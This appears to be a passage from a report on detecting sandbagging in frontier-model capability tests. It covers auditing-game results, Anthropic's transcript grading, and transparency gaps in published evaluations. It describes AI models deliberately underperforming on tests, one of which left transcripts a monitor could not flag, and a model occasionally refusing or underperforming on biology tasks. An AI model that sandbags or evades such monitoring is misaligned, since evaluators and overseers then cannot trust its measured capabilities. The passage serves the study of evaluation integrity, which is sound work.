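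Helpful-only training should remove a general reluctance to do dangerous tasks, since the training includes such tasks. Clymer doubts that it would remove underperformance confined to a few important tests. In the auditing game, training against refusals did not restore either sandbagger's performance. The helpful-only model for Mythos 5.1 also occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

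Anthropic also looks for sandbagging directly. It had another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar signs, according to a company passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This would probably catch a model that reasons openly about holding back, but it would be much less likely to catch one like the broad sandbagger in the auditing game, whose transcripts contained nothing suspicious for the blue team to find. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that models could lower their scores on such tests, as Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

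The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential. The public therefore couldn't tell whether the framework includes fine-tuning or, if it does, which prompts the models are fine-tuned with.

Of these developers, only OpenAI compares scores before and after task-specific training in its tests, and none reports training a model under a prompt selected by a search. Readers of these documents can't check whether the published score is at least as high as the best known prompt's score, which is the only part of the evaluator's problem that a combined search can settle.
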